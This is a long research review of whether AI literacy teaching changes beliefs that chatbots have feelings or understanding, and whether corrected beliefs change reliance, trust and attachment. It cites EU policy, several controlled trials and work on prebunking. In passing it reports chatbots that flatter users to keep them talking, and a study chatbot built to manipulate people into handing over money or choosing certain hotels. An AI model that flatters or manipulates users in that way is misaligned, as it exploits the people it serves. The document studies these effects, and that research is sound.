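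Article 4 of the EU AI Act does not mention feelings, understanding or human-likeness. It also leaves out most people who might form mistaken beliefs about chatbots. It covers an office worker who uses a chatbot on the job but not a teenager who uses a companion app. The company behind the app must consider its users when it trains its staff, but Article 4 does not require it to teach those users anything.

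The AILit Framework could still influence workplace training. Article 4 now instructs the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member state representatives, to recommend common objectives for AI literacy that take European competence frameworks into account. The preamble cites the AILit Framework as an example. The framework's statements about emotions and understanding could therefore reach adults, although the law does not require employers to use them.

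### Who writes, pays for and tests the material

The European Commission and OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025), the draft version of the AILit Framework, acknowledges financial assistance from the European Union and support from Code.org, an American non-profit best known for its programming lessons. Code.org, since renamed CodeAI, managed the research, drafting and consultation, according to jeremierostan's summary. Its donors have included Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which all sell AI products.

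It is hard to predict how such ties would affect lessons about minds. A company that sells AI companions may benefit if users believe the companion cares about them, while a company worried about lawsuits may prefer that users think of its chatbot as a tool. The framework's activity on streaks and overly agreeable answers encourages students to be suspicious of commercial design, so corporate influence has not removed all criticism. Even so, companies may find it convenient when a programme makes users responsible for correcting an impression their products create.

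Two OECD staff members and six university researchers wrote the PISA draft. One of the researchers, Jon Roozenbeek, is known for his work on prebunking, which means warning people about misleading claims or techniques before they encounter them. The draft cites this work and describes prebunking as a promising defence against misinformation, but does not apply it to beliefs about chatbots.

No evaluation of these programmes appears to have measured their effect on beliefs about chatbot minds. The evidence behind the AILit Framework is mostly consultation. Rowe reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft, and according to jeremierostan, 41 percent of the respondents were teachers. Teachers can judge whether an activity will work in a classroom, but their approval is not evidence of what students will believe afterwards. Adeloju and colleagues analysed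 what the guidance contains, not what students learned from it. The evidence about beliefs comes from a few experiments with much shorter lessons.

PISA could eventually provide some data. The draft proposes a student questionnaire on attitudes towards AI, including beliefs and emotional responses, and on how much students have been taught about AI. If the OECD added questions about whether chatbots can feel or pursue goals, researchers could compare the answers of students who had more and less teaching, but this would only show a correlation. The wording of the questions would also matter, because if "AI understands" is marked wrong, students could score well just by knowing the expected answer.

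## Does teaching how chatbots work change beliefs about their minds?

In the few experiments on this question, explaining how AI systems work slightly reduced people's tendency to attribute minds to them or had no effect. A short video presenting chatbots as caring companions increased that tendency. Most of the lessons took less than half an hour, and researchers usually questioned people right afterward, so a term of teaching could have quite different results.

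### Machines, tools or companions

The clearest test is *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which expands their 2025 study of 470 American adults. They randomly assigned people to four groups. Three watched a video about language models that lasted less than five minutes, and the fourth watched nothing. Everyone then rated language models on the same forty capacities, from 1 to 7.

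The three videos had the same narrator, who explained in each that language models learn from enormous amounts of text. The machine video was closest to an ordinary lesson on how chatbots work. In it, the narrator described how a model predicts the next word, adds it to the text and predicts again. For example, a model might continue "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." with "beach" or "mountains". In the tool video, the narrator listed uses for language models and gave tips on phrasing requests. The companion video showed the model as a robot figure instead of the plain box used in the other two. Its narrator compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

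People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 across the forty capacities, against 2.40 for everyone else. The published margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 0.84, so roughly

d = (2.76 − 2.40) / 0.84 ≈ 0.4.

The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were doing more than repeating what they had heard. The survey may still have encouraged them to agree with the narrator, because the researchers instructed them to base their answers on their own experience and on what they had just learned in the video.

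The machine and tool videos did not produce a matching fall. The group that watched nothing averaged 2.44, while the published figures imply an average of about 2.38 for the machine and tool groups combined. The margin of error on this 0.06 difference is about 0.2 in either direction, so a large reduction is unlikely, but a true fall of a quarter of a point would still fit the data.

Viewers of these two videos were, however, more confident than the no-video group that they could get a language model to do what they wanted, and those who saw the machine video felt more positive about language models in general. People who watched any of the three videos were also surer of their forty ratings, averaging 4.95 out of 7 for confidence, compared with 4.47 among those who watched nothing. Some of the forty questions have no agreed answer, so this extra confidence is not clearly an improvement.

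### Was there anything left to lower?

One reason the machine video changed so little may be a floor effect, meaning that most people's ratings were already near the bottom of the scale. Chen and colleagues sorted the forty capacities into three groups whose ratings rose and fell together. The capacities they labelled cognitive averaged 4.60, the emotional ones 1.75 and the physiological ones 1.12.

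The lowest possible rating was 1, or "not at all capable." People who had not seen the companion video rated emotional capacities 1.62 on average, so a lesson could have lowered that average by at most 0.62. The companion video raised it by 0.53. To lower it by as much, a lesson would have had to persuade nearly everyone to give the lowest rating on nearly every emotional item.

Averages this low can also hide the people a campaign would most want to reach. If 85 percent of participants answer 1 and the other 15 percent answer 5, the average is 1.6. A lesson that persuaded a third of that 15 percent to answer 1 instead would lower the average by only 0.2, and a trial of this size could easily miss that change.

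The sample probably included few people with strong beliefs about chatbots' feelings. The researchers recruited people who knew little about AI, but about 94 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. No more than 13 of the 470 had ever used Replika, an AI companion app. The participants also hadn't just talked to a chatbot, whereas in the ten-country study, 75 percent of participants rated GPT-4o as conscious after chatting with it. The two studies used different questions and scales, so their results are hard to compare. Still, people who have just had a friendly conversation with a chatbot might have more misperceptions for a lesson to correct.

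The floor effect does not explain the cognitive ratings, which averaged 4.47 outside the companion group and had plenty of room to fall. But there was less reason to expect them to fall, because the cognitive items included "doing computations" and "remembering things", and learning how language models work need not make someone more sceptical about either.

The machine video also used mental language. Language models rely on a mechanism called attention, which gives more weight to some parts of the text than to others. The narrator explained that it helps a model "pay attention" to clues, and "paying attention" was one of the forty capacities that viewers then rated. Anyone who teaches how chatbots work will run into this problem, because computer scientists have borrowed many technical terms from psychology.

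### A second trial, with a chatbot that contradicted itself

In August 2025, nine months after the first trial, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new people. This time they asked about ten capacities, five cognitive and five emotional. The companion video again raised the ratings, and the researchers found no sign that its effect had changed.

Ratings of the five cognitive capacities were lower than in the first trial (5.22 versus 5.58), while ratings of the five emotional capacities hardly differed. The researchers suggest that people had become more familiar with the technology. The two samples may also have differed from the start, because the researchers screened the first by knowledge of AI and the second by how often people used it.

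The new participants also used a fictitious chatbot called Theta to help them answer eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Half of Theta's replies contradicted themselves. For example, one stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving is completely banned in the area. Participants rated the ten capacities either before or after this task, in random order.

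Among people who had seen the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta rated cognitive capacities at 5.41 on average, compared with 5.83 for those who had not. The corresponding averages in the tool group were 4.79 and 5.33. Seeing a chatbot contradict itself may lower people's opinion of its reasoning more than a lecture on word prediction does. But the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers found no reliable difference when they combined all four groups. Working with Theta did not change the emotional ratings, so people can evidently conclude that a chatbot reasons badly without changing their view of whether it feels anything.

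The researchers also used the task to measure reliance, meaning how far people act on a chatbot's answers, by counting how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. Overall, the videos made no difference, with agreement between 74 and 77 percent in every group. But when Theta contradicted itself, people who had seen the machine video agreed with it 57 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent across all four groups. They still agreed with 87 percent of its consistent replies, so they had not become suspicious of everything it said.

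The machine video appears to have made people more careful with contradictory answers, although it did not measurably change their beliefs about a language model's mind. This caution did not necessarily make them more accurate, because the researchers had designed the study so that contradictory answers were right as often as consistent ones.

### Lessons on why voice assistants seem human

Another kind of lesson teaches people about their own reactions to machines. *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions* (Markus, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested two online modules of about 25 minutes each on students at the University of Würzburg. Both modules were about voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, and almost half of the students used such assistants less than once a month or never.

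One module, "The Humanity of Technology", explained why people treat machines socially. It began with Heider and Simmel's animation of moving shapes, then described how people keep social habits, such as returning favours, when they use computers, and applied these ideas to voice assistants. The other module, "Understanding and Avoiding Persuasion", covered the design features that make assistants seem human, the traits, such as loneliness, that make some users more susceptible, and ways to resist.

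Thirty-six students took the humanity module and 34 took the persuasion module. They rated voice assistants on five-point scales immediately before and after. The averages were:

| Perceived quality | Humanity module: before | Humanity module: after | Persuasion module: before | Persuasion module: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability (such as warm, friendly) | 2.68 | 2.58 | 2.77 | 2.60 |
| Animacy (such as alive, real) | 2.06 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
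| Agency (such as intentional, intelligent) | 3.64 | 3.47 | 3.74 | 3.71 |

The only change here that met the usual standard of statistical significance was the fall in agency after the humanity module. Markus and colleagues report it as d = 0.36, against 0.06 after the persuasion module. These figures look comparable to effect sizes from other trials, but they come from a different calculation. The researchers divided the average change by the standard deviation of the students' changes, which was smaller than the standard deviation of their scores. With the standard deviation of scores, which was about 0.79, the result for the humanity module is

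d = (3.64 − 3.47) / 0.79 ≈ 0.22.

Even this small effect is uncertain, because neither module had a control group. Students answered the same questions twice within a short time, and in between they learned that seeing assistants as human carries risks. Some may have changed their answers to match the lesson. However, ratings of animacy did not fall after the humanity module, which is some evidence against that explanation, because a student trying to please the researchers would presumably have rated the assistant as less "alive" and less "human-like".

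It is also unclear whether a lower agency score is an improvement. The scale combined "intentional" with "intelligent", "rational" and "self-reliant". A student's score could have fallen because they became less inclined to see intentions in Alexa, or because they decided Alexa was less useful than they had thought.

Markus and colleagues suggest that the persuasion module may have left perceived agency unchanged because explaining an assistant's clever persuasive tactics helped to preserve the impression of a competent, human-like agent. A teacher who warns that a chatbot flatters people to keep them talking could have the same problem, since the warning makes the chatbot sound like a schemer. The teacher could avoid this by explaining that a company designed or trained the product in a way that leads it to flatter people.

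Both modules changed trust more than they changed mind attribution. Students' trust in how voice assistants handle private information fell from 2.29 to 1.96 after the humanity module and from 2.35 to 1.92 after the persuasion module. People may revise their beliefs about whether a product is safe to confide in more readily than their beliefs about what kind of thing it is.

The same group had earlier developed a training on how voice assistants work, which Markus, Pfister and colleagues (2024) describe in *Effects of AI understanding-training on AI literacy, usage, self-determined interactions, and anthropomorphization*. In their 2025 paper, they credit this training with improving functional understanding, such as knowledge of how an assistant processes a voice command. But they rely on other researchers' work to argue that knowledge reduces anthropomorphism.

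### Taking the human words out

Some critics propose a simpler remedy: stop describing AI in human terms. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether this changes readers' opinions. They edited excerpts from published articles about language models and recommendation systems (programs that suggest what to watch or buy) into two versions with the same content. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

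The researchers analysed answers from 815 Americans. Of these, 718 answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one of the two styles. The other 97 read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, which let the researchers check that a single reading session could change opinions at all.

The researchers used Bayes factors, which show how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the evidence favoured the hypothesis that human-like and plain wording had the same effect. The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers. The warnings of catastrophe made people much more negative about AI's effect on society. The data on that question were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not.

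This is good evidence that the wording of a text has little immediate effect on people's opinions about AI. It is weaker evidence about how people see AI minds, because Hou and colleagues asked about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society, but not about whether AI can feel, know or intend anything.

Two of the results bear indirectly on mind attribution. Gray and colleagues found that people judged characters with more agency to be more deserving of punishment. If human-like wording had made AI seem to have more agency, readers might have assigned the AI system itself more of the blame for harm, but the evidence favoured no difference. In a separate writing task, participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Those who had read about language models in human-like terms did not use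 more such terms than those who had read the plain version.

The articles about catastrophe may have had more influence on participants' own language. After reading them, people described the chatbot in somewhat more human terms, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7. The researchers call this strong evidence, although they describe a slightly higher value as weak elsewhere in the same analysis. If the effect is real, warning people about powerful AI may encourage them to talk about chatbots in human terms, which many literacy programmes discourage.

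*From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of product descriptions, also found no overall effect of human-like wording. The researchers showed 954 people short pitches for eight pairs of invented products, including two legal advisers and two AI tutors. One product in each pair was described in human-like language and the other in plain language, and participants chose which they would trust more or which would give better results. The effect seemed to depend on the product and the kind of language. Like the responsibility questions, trust is at best an indirect sign of mind attribution, since someone may trust a calculator completely without believing that it thinks.

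The companion video may have produced a different result because its narrator used human-like words and also told viewers that language models understand people, show empathy and resemble a friend who cares. Hou and colleagues changed only the style of their text, and they conclude that readers may respond more to a text's substance than to its language. Teachers who avoid the phrase "AI thinks" may set a good example of precision, but there is little reason to expect that this alone will change what their students believe.

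### Building a chatbot, or just using one

Workshops can be a more active way to learn than watching a video. In one series, children and parents from several countries learned about conversational AI and built their own agents. Afterwards, their trust in such agents had changed, as had their ideas about what kind of partner they were talking to. They most often explained the changes in trust by mentioning something they had learned, such as where an agent gets its information, what it does with that information or how people program it.

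The workshops suggest that practical teaching can change how families think about chatbots. But the change does not necessarily make their beliefs more accurate or lead them to see less of a mind in a chatbot. A child who builds an agent could come to see it as less of a friend but more intelligent.

Training was one of the concepts participants found hardest. Students who do not understand it will struggle to see why a language model writes about feelings. They may learn that people program chatbots and imagine that someone typed in each reply, which was roughly true of ELIZA but not of current systems.

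Simply spending more time with a chatbot can strengthen the misperceptions that literacy programmes try to prevent. Han and Lee (2025), in *Learner perception changes of ChatGPT over ten days*, questioned 23 people before and after a Python course in which they used ChatGPT. Psychological anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human mental qualities in the chatbot, rose significantly, and so did trust. Privacy concerns also rose, so the learners had not become uncritical.

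This result could have several causes, since the study had only 23 participants and only compared their views before and after the course. The most plausible is that ChatGPT was useful. Participants reported that it made programming easier to start learning, and a beginner who gets patient, relevant help for ten days has some reason to start thinking of the helper as a person. The course taught programming with ChatGPT, not how ChatGPT works, so the result is not evidence that explanations backfire. It does show a risk for schools that plan to teach AI literacy mainly by having students use chatbots.

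Theta contradicted itself in half of its replies, and some people thought less of its cognitive abilities afterwards. The programming students had a helpful assistant and came to see it as more human. As chatbots make fewer obvious mistakes, lessons that depend on noticing those mistakes will probably become less effective. Students could not learn much about feelings from such lessons anyway, because many animals can feel pain but would do very badly at answering factual questions.

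### Why raising mind attribution was easier than lowering it

The floor effect explains part of the asymmetry, but the companion video also addressed the question more directly than the machine video did. Its narrator told viewers that language models understand and care about people, while the machine video's narrator described word prediction and left viewers to infer that they don't. How models predict words does not settle whether they understand or care, so viewers who left their ratings unchanged after the machine video may have reasoned well.

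The true opposite of the companion video would be a flat denial, like the statement in Delaware's school guidance that AI has no consciousness or emotions. None of these experiments tested such a statement on its own. It might well lower the ratings more than an explanation does, especially if it came from a trusted teacher. But that drop would mainly show that people had accepted the teacher's word. The denial could also leave them more certain about AI consciousness than the evidence justifies.

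The machine video may have told people little new. Only two of the 470 participants in the first trial had never heard of ChatGPT, and newspapers had already described language models as prediction machines. If many people in the no-video group had already absorbed that account, their ratings would have reflected it, and repeating it for five minutes would have made little difference. The idea that a language model is like a close friend was probably less familiar, so it could have changed people's views more.

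Researchers could test these explanations by recruiting people who already believe that a chatbot has feelings. They would teach some of them how chatbots work, simply tell others that the chatbot has no feelings, and teach the rest about an unrelated subject. They would then report the results for each belief separately instead of averaging them.

Trials also need to question people again later. The undergraduate project *In AI We Trust?*, at Worcester State University in Massachusetts, was designed to compare technical and human-like explanations of AI among 200 students, with measurements straight after the lesson and two weeks later. The researchers predicted that the technical explanation would reduce anthropomorphism and the human-like one would increase it, but their abstract gives no results. Trials like these have not yet shown how quickly the effects fade.

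More active teaching methods are also appearing. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model in training, which might make training easier to understand. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether this changes how easily AI persuades people, which is a separate question from whether people believe it has a mind.

The largest gap is that researchers in these trials did not test whether teaching prevents mistaken beliefs. They tried to change beliefs that people already held, and in the best-controlled trial most participants had few mistaken beliefs about feelings to begin with. Outside the laboratory, people regularly see messages like the companion video. Replika, for example, has advertised itself as an AI companion "who cares" and is "always on your side". Chen and colleagues note that it is unclear which message would prevail when people hear conflicting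 ones. A lesson that doesn't change ratings already near the minimum might still stop them from rising later. To find out, researchers would have to teach people how chatbots work before showing them the companion video.

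## Do corrected beliefs change how people use chatbots?

Correcting people's beliefs about a chatbot's mind probably does little by itself to change how they use it. People can respond socially to a machine they don't think has feelings, and they accept wrong answers from a program soon after reading about its flaws. Some lessons that were more active did change behaviour, but the researchers did not measure whether those lessons also changed beliefs about minds.

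### Being polite to a computer

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues argued that "computers are social actors", meaning that people automatically apply social rules to machines. Nass et al. (1999) tested this in *Are people polite to computers?*, using the fact that people usually judge someone more kindly to their face than when speaking to a third party.

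Students worked with a desktop computer that showed them twenty facts about American culture, tested them, and then displayed praise for its own performance as a tutor. One group rated the tutor on the same computer, and another rated it on an identical computer in the next room. The program had no face or voice, and its text never used the word "I". Even so, the same-computer group gave an average rating of 5.6, against 4.5 in the other group. Each group had ten students, and based on the published statistics, the effect was about d = 1.6, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

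According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), participants in this line of research reacted socially to computers even when they explicitly denied that computers warranted it. A lesson telling them that computers have no feelings would have repeated what they already believed.

The politeness result has not held up well, however. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7 (d = −0.03). The margin of error is about a third of a standard deviation, so there could be a small effect, but not one as large as the original.

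Heyselaar suggests that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new. Participants may instead have assumed that the two computers shared data over the internet, and so been polite on both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the new result for desktop computers but expects chatbots to be different, because they are still new and give stronger social cues.

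There is also evidence beyond this experiment that people's reactions can differ from their stated beliefs. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review in which users consistently ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems had none. They did this most when the system produced language and responded to what they had said, as chatbots do.

### Reading about ChatGPT and then using it

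If knowledge changes behaviour, people who have just learned how a chatbot works should be better at judging when to follow it. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested this with 36 final-year high school students in Estonia. Some read a short, general introduction to ChatGPT. The others read a longer one, which also explained that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, showed examples of its mistakes and gave advice on using it.

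The students then attempted eight maths puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and the students had to decide whether to use it. Four of the solutions were wrong.

| | Short introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct suggestions ignored | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Overall, students accepted 52.1 percent of the wrong suggestions. The 7-point gap between the groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was so small that the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of 13. The increase in ignoring correct suggestions was statistically significant (d = 0.78).

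Students who read the short introduction accepted 81 percent of the correct suggestions and 56 percent of the wrong ones, a gap of 25 percentage points. The gap was 14 points among students who read the longer text, so there is no sign that it made them more discerning. Puppart and Aru doubt that the longer text put students off ChatGPT in general, since that should also have made them accept fewer wrong suggestions. But these students did accept somewhat fewer, and a larger trial might have confirmed the difference.

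Rejecting good advice hurt students more in the experiment than it usually would. Once a student turned down a suggestion, the researchers removed it from the list of possible answers, so anyone who rejected a correct suggestion got the puzzle wrong. Outside the experiment, a doubtful student could work through the problem and arrive at the same answer. As chatbots become more accurate, though, general suspicion will lead people to reject more good advice for every mistake it helps them avoid.

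Students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations, perhaps because they already knew those. They also spent no more time deciding whether to accept its suggestions. The researchers excluded five other students who spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text, but a public campaign would have many readers like them.

The researchers chose wrong solutions that looked convincing, so the 52.1 percent figure does not show how often students go wrong in everyday use. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed students' own conversations with ChatGPT about quiz questions. In 46 of about 315 attempts, a student ignored a correct suggestion and answered incorrectly, and in 13, a student followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer. These counts partly depend on how often ChatGPT was wrong, so they cannot show which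 tendency was stronger.

Lack of knowledge may not be the main reason people accept wrong answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Offering money for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 9 to 16 percent, still below the 27 percent people achieved without AI. If a financial reward did not get most people to check the answers, a short explanation of word prediction is unlikely to do so.

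### Practice instead of reading

Lessons that include practice have had better results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models work and fail. They then practised predicting whether a prompt (a request to the chatbot) would get a useful answer, checking the answer and revising the prompt.

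Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop used a chatbot to help solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information. The workshop pupils accepted 51.5 percent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7 percent in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the other pupils. They accepted nearly as many of the good prompts as the other pupils, and were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

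These pupils seem to have become more selective, while the Estonian students mostly became more suspicious. But the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Also, 27 workshop pupils missed the test. Pupils' questionnaire answers about AI did not reliably predict how they used it, so a campaign that measures success by questionnaire could miss a change in behaviour or report one that didn't happen.

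In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, 274 Americans either watched a video about the history of AI or played LLMimic, the role-playing game about a model's training, for about 15 minutes. Players predicted the next words in a text, imitated sample answers, and chose between two answers to earn a higher reward score. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked them to donate to a children's charity, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or steered them towards certain hotels. Participants knew that no real money was involved.

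Players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average, against 51.4 for those who watched the video:

d = (55.2 − 51.4) / 6.5 ≈ 0.6.

The game also reduced the odds of persuasion by 42 percent. The odds are the share of people persuaded divided by the share not persuaded, so if half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37 percent of players would have been. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4 to 65 percent.

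The gain in AI literacy did not explain this resistance. People with higher literacy scores were no less likely to give in, and the game lowered trust in AI no more than the video did. The game also included examples of manipulation and emotional appeals, so players may have learned to recognise a sales pitch.

The resistance extended beyond dishonest requests, since players were also somewhat less likely to donate to the charity. The researchers did not ask participants whether they thought the chatbot had a mind, or test whether the effect lasted.

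### Does seeing a mind make people trust a chatbot too much?

One common argument for correcting beliefs about chatbot minds is that people who see a mind in a chatbot will trust it too much. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) ran the best test of this in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 American adults 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from people who had taken the test earlier, and it was right about 62 percent of the time. Participants switched 58 percent of the time when it differed from their first answer.

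Participants also rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was, from 1 to 100. Those who gave higher ratings were slightly less willing to take its advice (a correlation of −0.10). This accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation between people, and the researchers could not rule out that the two were unrelated. But they found strong evidence against a positive relationship, since the data were about 50 times more probable if consciousness ratings and advice-taking were unrelated than if they were positively related.

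The researchers then looked separately at experience and agency, which they call intelligence. People who rated ChatGPT higher on capacities such as memory and reasoning took more of its advice, while those who rated it higher on capacities such as happiness and fear took less. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be unpredictable or biased.

Believing that a chatbot has feelings, then, does not seem to make people follow its answers to factual questions, so persuading them that it has none might not change how much they rely on it. Lowering their opinion of its intelligence might make them rely on it less, but could also lead them to reject good advice, as the Estonian students did.

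These results are only correlations, but the second trial by Chen and colleagues is consistent with them. In that trial, the companion video raised ratings of both kinds of capacity but didn't make people agree with the chatbot more often.

People's statements about trust don't match their decisions. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25). This may explain why questionnaire studies often link human-likeness to trust.

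Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, found that the more human a financial advice chatbot seemed to its 1,256 users, the more they trusted it and, on the whole, the less risky they thought its advice was. Users who knew little about finance saw less risk when the chatbot seemed more human, while those who knew a lot saw more. Knowledge of the subject may therefore protect people in a way that knowledge of AI does not, although the researchers measured people's impressions rather than their investment decisions.

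Beliefs about a chatbot's feelings may matter more when the advice is personal. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 people who used either ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week. Replika users attributed far more of a mind to their chatbot (d = 1.19). Both groups trusted their chatbot's competence almost equally (d = 0.05), but Replika users had much higher emotional trust, such as being willing to admit their worst mistakes (d = 1.20). The two groups had chosen different products and differed in other ways, so the survey can't show that seeing a mind makes people confide more. It does suggest that studies of factual advice alone could miss an important effect.

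### Attachment among people who know it is software

Many people become attached to chatbots without believing that the chatbots are conscious. In the survey by Manoli and colleagues, 27.7 percent of the Replika users thought that some AI was already sentient, but as a group they reported much more love for their chatbot than the ChatGPT users did (d = 1.31). In interviews, users of both products described deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities. However, Replika users rated their own chatbot much higher for sentience than ChatGPT users did, so some were probably undecided.

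Similar statements are common in online forums. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, quotes a user who wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him." The community bans discussion of AI sentience, so its posts cannot show how many members think AI is sentient. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found that about a fifth of the posts in a forum for the companion service Character.AI involved emotional attachment. One person had created a chatbot to feel that they were talking again to someone they had lost, and added that they knew it wasn't real.

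*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* uses the term "dual consciousness" for knowing that a chatbot cannot truly care while still feeling connected to it. Users interviewed for *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) often went back and forth instead, treating the chatbot as a partner at some times and as "just a machine" at others.

Much of what people value in a companion chatbot does not depend on a false belief, so it remains true after a lesson on how language models work. The chatbot still replies at any hour and responds to what the user has just written. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, quotes one user who praised theirs for never asking for anything in return.

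A large experiment shows that attachment can grow even when people know they are talking to an AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model to be warm and try to build a relationship with some people, and to be cold and formal with others. People with the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Their beliefs about AI consciousness in general had also shifted by the end, so belief may still play a part in attachment. But a relationship with a chatbot may also change people's beliefs, in which case a lesson given beforehand might not last.

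Other evidence suggests that seeing a chatbot as human can increase its effect on someone's relationships. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. After 21 days, the chatbot had not significantly affected people's social lives overall, but those who saw it as more human reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. That impact wasn't necessarily harmful. These people also tended to have a stronger desire for social connection, which could explain both why they saw the chatbot as more human and why they reported a greater impact.

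### Harms that a corrected belief could prevent

Correcting a belief is most likely to help when a harmful decision depends directly on a factual mistake, because learning the facts removes the reason for the decision. Someone who thinks a human is typing may send money to help that person. Someone who believes a chatbot's promise of secrecy may tell it things that the company then stores.

Learning that most experts doubt current systems feel anything could also lead some people to reconsider the sacrifices they make for a chatbot, such as staying up late because they are sure it would be hurt if they left. But this won't work for everyone. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes a user who understood that the chatbot was artificial and still felt that an offline relationship might betray it.

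Comșa notes that seeing a mind in a chatbot can also lead people to blame it for harm. A lesson on who designs and trains chatbots could remind them of the company's role.

Grief over a lost companion is harder to prevent by correcting beliefs about chatbot minds. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of research on what happens when companies change or withdraw companion chatbots, includes a study of Replika users who grieved after updates and technical faults disrupted the relationship. They had lost something they valued, whether or not they thought it was conscious. Such users may also learn little from warnings about dependency. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 827 companion users, many of whom already recognised that risk.

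Practice in checking chatbots' answers is a more promising way to help people catch wrong ones than a lesson about chatbot minds. A teacher could run a workshop like the French one without mentioning consciousness.

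## How large are the effects of media literacy and prebunking?

Short lessons about misinformation make people clearly better at recognising the tricks the lessons cover. They have a smaller effect on what people believe, and there is little evidence that they change what people share on real social networks.

Media literacy and prebunking lessons are the best-tested attempts to protect beliefs by teaching, though none of them is about chatbots. The trials on chatbot minds left open whether a lesson protects people against misleading messages they meet later, but researchers have tested this for misinformation in dozens of trials with tens of thousands of people. Errors are also easier to measure in these trials than in trials on chatbot minds, because fact-checkers can usually establish whether a headline is false.

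### How prebunking works

Prebunking is based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. He thought that exposing people to a weak version of an argument could prepare them to resist a stronger one, much as a vaccine made from a weakened virus prepares the body to fight the real one.

Prebunking means warning people that someone may try to mislead them, showing them a weak example and explaining what is wrong with it. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a study in which researchers warned participants that some political actors mislead the public about climate change, and gave them facts to refute the misleading claims. This partly protected participants when they then saw the full misinformation.

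That lesson was about one set of claims, but newer ones teach people to recognise techniques used in many different claims. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five animated videos of about 90 seconds, which they made with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Each covers one technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (presenting two options as if there were no others), scapegoating or personal attacks. The examples are harmless and funny, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy* to illustrate incoherence. Other lessons are games, such as *Bad News*, in which players take the part of someone who spreads misinformation.

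A prebunking lesson about chatbots could warn people that companies advertise some chatbots as friends, show them a slogan such as "the AI companion who cares", and explain that the slogan is not evidence that the chatbot has feelings. The impression people get from the conversation itself would be harder to prebunk, because nobody has made a claim that a teacher could refute in advance.

McGuire's theory also assumed that people start with a correct belief that needs protecting. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* lists this assumption as a limitation, because many people lack such a belief on controversial subjects. Many chatbot users have no settled view to protect, and some already believe that their chatbot cares about them. Lessons about techniques suit these users better because they do not depend on existing beliefs.

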